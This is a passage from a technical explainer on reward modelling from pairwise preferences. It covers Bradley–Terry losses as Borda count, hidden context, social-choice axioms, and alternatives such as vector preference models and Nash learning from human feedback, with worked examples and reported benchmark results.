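A reward model usually learns from many raters' choices without data on who made each one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the model's data, such as the rater's identity, tastes or instructions.

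They proved that, when the compared pairs are drawn uniformly at random and the network can give each answer any score, the Bradley–Terry loss ranks answers by Borda count. An answer's Borda count is its average win rate against the alternatives, and the name comes from a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the minimum of the loss, the push on every score is zero, so each answer's actual win rate equals its predicted one:

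average win rate of y = average over rivals z of σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The right-hand side rises with r(y), so an answer with a higher win rate must have a higher score. Zermelo derived the equation in 1929, but only for preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model.

The exact match with win rates depends on the logistic curve. A probit loss multiplies each difference between actual and predicted wins by a factor that varies with the reward gap, so its scores need not follow the win rates exactly.

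In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), five people rank three colours. Two rank red first, then green, then blue, and the other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Each colour gets a point for every colour below it on each person's list, so red has 7 points, blue has 6 and green has 2. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these preferences gives red a score 0.31 higher than blue's, which predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, when only 40% do.

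Red leads because every rater prefers it to green, so the result depends on how often green appears in the data. If green appears less than half as often as each of the other two colours, blue ranks first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can also manipulate the result. If two of the blue supporters claimed to prefer green to red, red would drop to 5 points and blue would win.

### Average win rate and average benefit

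Borda count also leaves out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Its users compare answers with and without information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth −1 to the 80% of users with high incomes, who find it a small nuisance, and 10 to the other 20%. Mentioning the grant then has an average value of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. But 80% of users prefer the answer without it, so the fitted reward gap is log(0.2/0.8) ≈ −1.39, and RLHF trains the chatbot to leave it out.

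If the grant information were worth only 1 to low-income students, its average value would be −0.6, and leaving it out would be better on average. The comparisons would be the same in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, in general, no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data. Changing the loss therefore can't solve the problem, which lies in what raters are asked. Regression on numerical ratings could recover the averages if people used the rating scale to report how much they cared.

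Borda count and average utility rank answers the same way if people's individual departures from the average behave like independent noise with the same distribution for every answer. In that case, the Bradley–Terry loss ranks answers by average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that giving less weight to extreme preferences may sometimes be desirable, since a system that served the people with the most extreme views could be dangerous.

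"Distributional Preference Learning" measured hidden context in Anthropic's public preference data, where some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. It also tested reward models on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

| Training data | Harmful answer scored higher | Helpfulness choices predicted correctly |
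|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The mixed model was much less resistant to jailbreaks than the model trained on harmlessness alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues then trained models that give each answer a distribution of scores, as the Gaussian reward model does. In one, differences between answers explained 53% of the variation in scores on the mixed data, compared with 89% on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data. In another, scoring each answer by the bottom 1% of its distribution cut the jailbreak rate from 32.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%.

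### Unanimity and majorities

Researchers in social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences into a group decision, judge voting rules by the requirements they satisfy. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, applied two of these requirements to reward models:

- Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers one answer to another, it must get the higher score.
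- Pairwise majority consistency: if the majority's choices on every pair form a consistent ranking, the scores must follow that ranking.

In the colour example, the fitted scores violate the majority requirement because they put red first even though a majority prefers blue to red and red to green. Pareto optimality holds as long as each answer's score can be set independently, because an answer that everyone prefers to another also has the higher average win rate. Ge and colleagues proved that this guarantee can fail when the reward must be a weighted sum of fixed features.

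A version of their counterexample uses two features, detail and warmth. Sixty percent of raters value the sum of the two, and the other 40% only want less detail. Three answers have (detail, warmth) values of (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), so the first group ranks them in that order and the second group in reverse. The best Bradley–Terry fit puts a weight of 0.27 on detail and 0 on warmth. Each answer then gets a near-copy, and the copy of the third is slightly less detailed and slightly warmer, at (−0.01, 0.02). Both groups prefer this copy to the original. The new comparisons barely change the weights, so the model still rewards detail and scores the copy below the original.

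The disputed comparisons dominate the loss because they are between very different answers, while the answers in the unanimous comparison differ only slightly. Ge and colleagues proved this failure for any loss that is convex and never decreases as the model's error grows, including the hinge loss. The probit loss also meets these conditions, so switching to a probit link would not prevent the failure.

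A more flexible reward model may not prevent it either. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, extended the result to polynomials of any fixed degree and to small neural networks with one hidden layer. They consider unanimity most relevant when a developer has answers judged against a few written principles instead of by many people. In that setting, a reward model could give a higher score to an answer that is both less helpful and more toxic.

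They also found that Pareto optimality holds again for weighted sums if the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly and the two answers are the same distance apart in every pair. Even then, the majority requirement can fail.

### A model that was accurate before training

*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines a different use of the loss, in which developers read probabilities directly from the trained model. The language model read a description of a robot arm about to push a cube past another object and gave a probability to each of 12 outcomes, nine of them hazards. The researchers knew the true probabilities because they had simulated every scene under 80 combinations of friction, delay and position error. Before Bradley–Terry training, the model's estimates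 of the chance of a hazard were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points on new layouts.

They then trained the model on comparisons. A simulated judge with access to the actual outcome picked the closer of two described outcomes, and the loss treated the model's own probabilities as Bradley–Terry strengths. After training, the model assigned 33% to 43% of its probability to outcomes that none of the 80 simulations of a scene had produced.

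Suppose a cube stops at the left or the right of a table, each half the time, and never in the middle. If the outcome closer to the truth wins each comparison, "middle" beats "left" whenever the cube stops on the right, and beats "right" whenever it stops on the left. Each outcome therefore beats each of the others half the time, so the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three a probability of one third, including "middle", which never happens.

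More comparisons did not remove the distortion. The best Bradley–Terry fit, which Shi and colleagues calculated before training, put about 38 points on outcomes that never occurred. With the same comparisons, a loss that accounted for the judge's rule put less than 1 point there in the main tests. The comparisons therefore contained the right information, but the Bradley–Terry loss did not recover it.

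The Borda result assumes uniformly drawn pairs, so it does not fully describe what the loss learned here. Shi and colleagues drew most candidate outcomes from the model's own predictions, as a developer might. The best fit's ranking then differed from the Borda count's in 107 of 153 scenes.

The effect on the robot's decisions varied. The researchers had chosen a risk threshold for the original model, above which the robot should not push. With that threshold, the trained model wrongly refused about 13% of pushes, up from 1.7%, and earned about 3 points less utility per decision than the model whose loss accounted for the judge's rule. Choosing a new threshold closed this gap, but it required the true outcomes that the comparisons were supposed to replace. When the researchers excluded four physically impossible outcomes, about 29 points of misplaced probability remained, but the average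 utility shortfall fell below 1 point.

This is strong evidence that the scores can't be read as event frequencies. It is weaker evidence about chatbots, since RLHF does not use reward scores that way. The study used one 1.5-billion-parameter model and one simulated task, and it omitted the reference policy that DPO normally uses.

### How large are the failures in use?

Several of the researchers who proved these results are cautious about their practical importance. Ge and colleagues stress that their work is theoretical and not meant to outperform existing methods. Halpern and colleagues don't expect perfect unanimity to be common, and note that the standard methods have worked well on tasks where raters largely agree.

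Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before training. Halpern and colleagues explain that this changes the voting rule from Borda to Copeland, which ranks answers by how many rivals they beat by majority. In the colour example, blue then wins both its contests and ranks first. But a 51% majority counts as much as a unanimous one, so an undefeated answer has no finite best-fitting score.

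In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) used real data that recorded who made each judgment. They searched for a weighted sum of features that violated as few unanimous and majority preferences as possible. On the Machine Deliberation dataset, the weighted sum they found had 16.12% fewer violations than a Bradley–Terry fit, so at least that share of the Bradley–Terry violations was avoidable without a richer model. The result covers linear rewards, not large networks trained end to end.

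To measure how much the choice of training data matters, Pukdee and colleagues trained four linear rewards on top of the same fixed language model, each on 10,000 pairs from a different public dataset. They tested all four on the same UltraFeedback comparisons, which were labeled by another reward model. Accuracy ranged from 74.0% after training on Anthropic's data to 82.2% after training on UltraFeedback itself. Part of the gap reflects a difference in subject, since Anthropic's data has more comparisons about safety.

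Reinforcement learning can enlarge these errors because it can turn a small reward gap into an overwhelming preference. In the colour example, with a KL penalty of β = 0.1 and a reference policy that names red and blue equally often, the optimal policy would name red about 21 times as often as blue, although most people prefer blue. None of these studies trained a chatbot on rewards with such errors and asked people whether its answers had become worse.

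## What do models without a single score offer, and what do they cost?

A model that gives each answer one score cannot represent a cycle of preferences, whatever curve it uses to turn the reward gap into a probability. Researchers have therefore built models that drop the curve, the score or both. Statisticians often call such models nonparametric, but they use the word for two different kinds of flexibility.

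### Two meanings of nonparametric

Chu and Ghahramani's Gaussian process was nonparametric in the sense that it assumed no formula for how an item's features determine its value. A large neural network has nearly the same freedom, since it can learn almost any pattern of scores. But the reward model still passes the reward gap through σ, so a more flexible network can't fit the three birthday poems any better.

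A model can also drop the fixed curve that turns a pair of scores into a preference probability. It might keep the scores but leave the curve unknown, keep only a ranking, or predict each pair's probability without assuming any consistent order.

### A ranking without a curve

*Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) assumes only that the items have a true order and that a higher item does at least as well as a lower one against every opponent. This assumption, called strong stochastic transitivity, implies that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C.

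Every model with one score per item and a rising curve meets this condition, but many preferences that meet it fit no such model. Shah and colleagues give the example of four cars that travel 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre. Buyers always choose a car that is better by at least 10, and otherwise they mostly go by comfort. They prefer car 1 to car 2 in 6 cases out of 8, car 3 to car 4 in 5 out of 8, car 1 to car 3 in 7 out of 8, and car 2 to car 4 always. Since the preference for 1 over 2 is stronger than that for 3 over 4, any scores must satisfy

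r₁ − r₂ > r₃ − r₄.

Adding r₂ − r₃ to both sides gives r₁ − r₃ > r₂ − r₄. The preference for 1 over 3 should then be at least as strong as the preference for 2 over 4, but it is weaker, so no choice of curve can fit these preferences.

The birthday poems are another such case. With the free-verse poem ranked between the two rhyming ones, the raters' preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity.

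Shah and colleagues justify this assumption by citing psychological and economic experiments, the earliest from 1959, in which models with a fixed curve fitted people's choices poorly. They quote one team's conclusion that strong stochastic transitivity "usually survives scrutiny". Those experiments did not involve chatbot answers, but they suggest that the fixed curve is a riskier assumption than the ranking.

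Replacing Bradley–Terry with strong stochastic transitivity requires surprisingly little extra data. Suppose raters compare each pair of n items once, and we estimate the whole table of preference probabilities. Under Bradley–Terry, the best achievable average squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Shah and colleagues proved that it shrinks at the same rate under strong stochastic transitivity, apart from a logarithmic factor. Under the weak form, where A beating B and B beating C more than half the time implies only that A beats C more than half the time, the worst-case error is almost as bad as with no assumption.

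Computing the estimate is harder without a single score. Shah and colleagues' best estimator searches over every possible ranking, and 20 items have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rankings. Their fast alternative strips noise from the table with a standard matrix decomposition, but its error shrinks only as 1/√n. With 10,000 items, ignoring constants and logarithms, its error would be 0.01, compared with 0.0001 for the best estimator. *Breaking the 1/√n Barrier* (2018) describes a fast method that would bring the error to about 0.001. Carpentier and Verzelen (2025), in *Statistical and computational challenges in ranking*, report that later work has narrowed the gap further but not closed it. For a related model, in which experts answer questions instead of competing with one another, researchers have found a fast, optimal method.

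Shah and colleagues' estimators have a more basic problem for reward modelling. If raters compare only a share p of the pairs among n answers, the error is proportional to 1/(pn). In a typical preference dataset each answer appears in one comparison, so pn is about 1 and the error does not shrink as the dataset grows. A reward model avoids this limit by scoring every answer with one network, but the estimators fill in a table of fixed items and can't be applied to a new text.

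### Scores with an unknown curve

*Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) assumes that a reward exists, but only that the probability of a preference rises smoothly with the reward gap and is symmetric around one half. The method never estimates the reward. It nudges the policy's parameters in a random direction, collects batches of behaviour from the old and nudged policies, and collects repeated judgments of which batch is better. It then moves the parameters in that direction if the nudged policy wins the majority vote, and in the opposite direction otherwise. The vote needs to give only the sign of the reward difference, so the exact shape of the curve relating reward gap to preference probability doesn't matter.

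Zhang and Ying proved that this converges for general reinforcement-learning problems. Under their guarantee, a language model would need a very large number of comparisons, because every round needs new ones and the number of rounds grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

Among language-model rewards, a closer relative is the model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, which gives each answer a probability for every rating from 1 to 9. The chance that one answer's rating exceeds another's depends on the whole of both distributions, so no single curve converts the gap between their averages into a probability. Such a model can even represent a weak cycle. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, describe three sets of numbers that show how:

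- A's rating is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 9.
- B's rating is equally likely to be 1, 6 or 8.
- C's rating is equally likely to be 3, 5 or 7.

All three average 5. If the ratings are independent, A beats B in five of the nine combinations, B beats C in five, and C beats A in five.

### One vector per answer

A general preference model directly predicts the probability that one answer will be preferred to another. A network can do this by reading both answers together, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of answers. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) presents a model that reads each answer only once.

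In the simplest version, the network reads the prompt and one answer and returns two numbers, a and b. For answers i and j, the model computes

s(i, j) = a_i · b_j − b_i · a_j

and predicts that people prefer i with probability σ(s). Swapping the answers changes only the sign of s, so the two probabilities always add up to 1. If b is 1 for every answer, s reduces to a_i − a_j, which is the Bradley–Terry model with a as the reward.

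The model can represent a cycle by placing the answers on a circle of radius 1, where a and b are the cosine and sine of each answer's angle. The score s(i, j) is then the sine of the angle from i to j. If A is at 0°, B at 120° and C at 240°, the angle from each answer to the next is 120°, including from C back to A. The sine of 120° is 0.866, and σ(0.866) is 0.70, so each answer beats the next 70% of the time. Minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss on this cycle gives 50% for every pair.

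Zhang and colleagues still use the logistic curve, but it imposes no restriction here, because s can take any value for each pair of answers and so can produce any probability strictly between 0 and 1. For more complicated preferences, they give each answer several (a, b) pairs and add up the results, with weights that depend on the prompt. They proved that enough (a, b) pairs can reproduce any table of preferences. In practice they use between one and four, which assumes that a few dimensions are enough. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025), a statistics paper, similarly assumes that the table of probabilities is close to a low-rank matrix.

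With only one (a, b) pair, the model cannot place a clear winner above a cycle. An answer that beats A, B and C would need all three to lie within the half-circle ahead of it, but they are spread around the whole circle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, proved that, for any fixed number of pairs, some cycle leaves no room for such a winner. They solve the problem by putting the reward back:

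s(i, j) = (r_i − r_j) + cyclic part.

An excellent answer then gets a high r and beats every answer in the cycle. Each answer needs one extra number, and the model still processes it only once.

| Model | Fits the birthday poems | Fits a 70% cycle | Network passes to compare 16 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score, any fixed curve | No | No | 16 |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | Yes | No | Does not read texts |
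| One vector per answer | Yes | Yes | 16 |
| Network that reads both answers | Yes | Yes | 120 |

### Vectors against Bradley–Terry

Zhang and colleagues first built datasets of artificial cycles by taking answers with separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, and using a different quality to decide each comparison. Their model correctly predicted 100% of the test comparisons in all four datasets, while Bradley–Terry predicted between 50% and 63%. A consistent ranking can get at most 67% of a three-way cycle right, so Bradley–Terry came fairly close to the best any single score could do in three of the four datasets.

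On RewardBench, the vector model scored 82.3% and Bradley–Terry 74.9% when both started from a language model with 2 billion parameters. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the scores were 91.9% and 90.6%. The vector model's scores are the best from four vector sizes. RewardBench has only two answers per prompt, so it contains no cycles, and a single score per answer could in principle get every item right. The gains must therefore come from something other than the ability to represent cycles, perhaps from the prompt-dependent weights or from vectors being easier to train.

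Zhang and colleagues then used both kinds of model to train an 8-billion-parameter chatbot. They trained it with an existing method, self-play preference optimization (SPPO), and with their own variant, which replaces SPPO's win probabilities with the scores s. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a language model judges the chatbot's answers against GPT-4 Turbo's. The table gives the chatbot's raw win rate and its win rate corrected for the judge's bias towards long answers, both in percent, after three rounds of training.

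| Preference model and training method | Raw: Bradley–Terry | Raw: vectors | Length-corrected: Bradley–Terry | Length-corrected: vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, SPPO | 42.1 | 45.6 | 40.0 | 36.1 |
| 2 billion parameters, variant | 44.2 | 48.3 | 42.2 | 37.7 |
| 8 billion parameters, SPPO | 40.9 | 41.6 | 42.6 | 39.5 |
| 8 billion parameters, variant | 38.6 | 41.5 | 40.4 | 39.0 |

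Over all three rounds, the vector model had the higher raw win rate in all 12 comparisons but the lower length-corrected rate in 10 of them. Its chatbots wrote longer answers every time. Zhang and colleagues emphasise the raw win rate, but the corrected figures suggest that much of the advantage came from longer answers.

### Beating every other policy

With cyclic preferences, no answer is best, so a developer needs another goal for training. Munos and colleagues chose the policy that does best against its toughest opponent:

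π* = the policy π that maximises the minimum, over all rival policies π′, of P(π beats π′).

P(π beats π′) is the chance that people prefer an answer from π to one from π′. If two players both use π*, neither can do better by switching, so π* is a Nash equilibrium and no rival can beat it more than half the time. In the symmetric 70% cycle, π* gives each answer a third of the time, as in optimal rock-paper-scissors play.

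An uneven cycle of preferences shows how the equilibrium differs from reward maximisation. Suppose 30% of raters prefer answer 2 to answer 1, 35% prefer answer 1 to answer 3, and 35% prefer answer 3 to answer 2, and each group picks at random within the other pairs. Bradley–Terry gives answer 1 a slightly higher score than the others, so a policy that maximises reward without a KL penalty always writes answer 1, although 65% of raters would pick answer 2 over it. The equilibrium policy writes answers 1 and 2 each 35% of the time and answer 3 30% of the time. If the first group grew to slightly more than a third, the reward-maximising policy would switch entirely to answer 2, but the equilibrium policy would barely change. Munos and colleagues think the mixture better reflects a diverse population, though a user who asks only once still gets one answer, chosen at random.

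The two goals can disagree even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly true. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses of strengths 1, 9 and 2. Their rewards are the logarithms, 0, 2.20 and 0.69. Always writing the second response is best for both goals. But suppose the policy must write the first response twice as often as the second, and consider two policies that obey this rule:

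- The mixture writes the first response two-thirds of the time and the second one-third. Its average reward is 2.20/3, or 0.73.
- The alternative always writes the third response, for a reward of 0.69.

The mixture has the higher reward. But the third response beats the first 2/3 of the time and the second 2/11 of the time, so it beats the mixture with probability

(2/3) × (2/3) + (1/3) × (2/11) = 50/99,

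or 50.5%. The second response's large lead raises the average reward a great deal, but in a comparison it can only win once. The rule is contrived, though Munos and colleagues point out that a strong KL penalty can have a similar effect. In this example, the disagreement is over one percentage point.

Their preference model was a 3-billion-parameter network that read a text and two summaries of it and estimated the probability that people preferred the first. They trained it on 92,820 of the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had released. Its accuracy on held-out comparisons peaked at about 0.78, compared with 0.76 for a Bradley–Terry reward model of the same size.

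A model that takes pairs of answers as input also estimates a separate probability for each pair, so with enough data the mix of answers in the dataset doesn't affect its estimates the way it affects Bradley–Terry rewards. A developer could keep the same model and extend it when a new policy starts to write different answers.

### The costs

Language models process text in sequence, so the output of a model that reads two answers together can change when the answers swap places. Comparing 16 drafts in pairs may therefore take 240 passes instead of 120. Zhang and colleagues note that shuffling the training data reduces this order effect but doesn't remove it. Models that represent each answer as a vector avoid both the order effect and the extra passes.

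Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward for each answer, and neither kind of model provides one. A developer can average an answer's results against a sample of rivals, as Zhang and colleagues do, but the average depends on which rivals are sampled. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a way to use the vector score in a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The method adds a monitor that adjusts the weights of the score's dimensions during training to keep the policy from exploiting them.

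Training also becomes harder, because a policy's opponent changes as the policy improves. In many methods for solving games, only the average of the policies approaches the equilibrium, so a developer would have to store many past policies and mix them. Munos and colleagues devised an algorithm whose latest policy converges, at least when the policy is a simple table of probabilities. In the version for language models, the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the reference policy. With PaLM 2 Large as the judge, the policy trained with the best blend beat a standard RLHF policy 60% of the time, while one trained against the reference policy alone won only 15% of the time. Munos and colleagues say these experiments were not meant to show that their approach is better than RLHF.

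The equilibrium has no simple equivalent of DPO either. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, show that with a KL penalty the equilibrium has a familiar form:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · e^(P(y beats π*)/β).

The reward is now the probability of beating π*, so π* appears on both sides of the equation. In DPO, a vote between two answers is direct evidence about the gap between their rewards. Here that gap depends on how often each answer beats π*, which a vote between the two doesn't reveal. IPO gets a simple loss by replacing π* with a fixed opponent, the source of the dataset's answers. Munos and colleagues note that IPO can also approximate the equilibrium if the policy generates new pairs as it trains, but then a person or a model has to judge those pairs.

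Wu and colleagues also proved that a simple algorithm learns the equilibrium with a total shortfall that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. But their bound includes a factor of e^(1/β), where β is the penalty weight. At the weight of 0.008 that Munos and colleagues used, this factor is about 10⁵⁴, so the guarantee has no practical use at such settings.

### Do the gains repay the costs?

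The measured gains are small except for one, which came from a small model. The vector model's lead on RewardBench fell from 7.4 points to 1.3 when the underlying language model grew from 2 billion to 8 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues report that their hybrid consistently beats both Bradley–Terry and the plain vector model on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the test, by 1.23% in the example they highlight. The hybrid's advantage was clearest on questions with several equally good answers, which involve ties rather than cyclic preferences.

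They also trained chatbots with the hybrid and reached a length-corrected win rate of 44.75% on AlpacaEval 2.0, higher than SPPO with either of the other models. But they also changed the training method, which starts with the ordinary reward and gradually adds the cyclic part, because they found it useful to establish an overall standard of quality first.

Cycles may not require abandoning scores. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) examines choices made by language models, which sometimes form cycles. It proposes that a language model combines several internally consistent rankings, and it represents the choices with a mixture of Bradley–Terry models plus some random answers. A developer who knows which human rater made each choice could likewise fit a separate set of scores to each group of raters.

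A developer who only wants higher accuracy has simpler options. Wang and colleagues' scaled loss needs no new training algorithm and still gives every answer a single score. It gained about as much on RewardBench as the vector model did at 8 billion parameters, though the two gains aren't directly comparable because the models and data differed.
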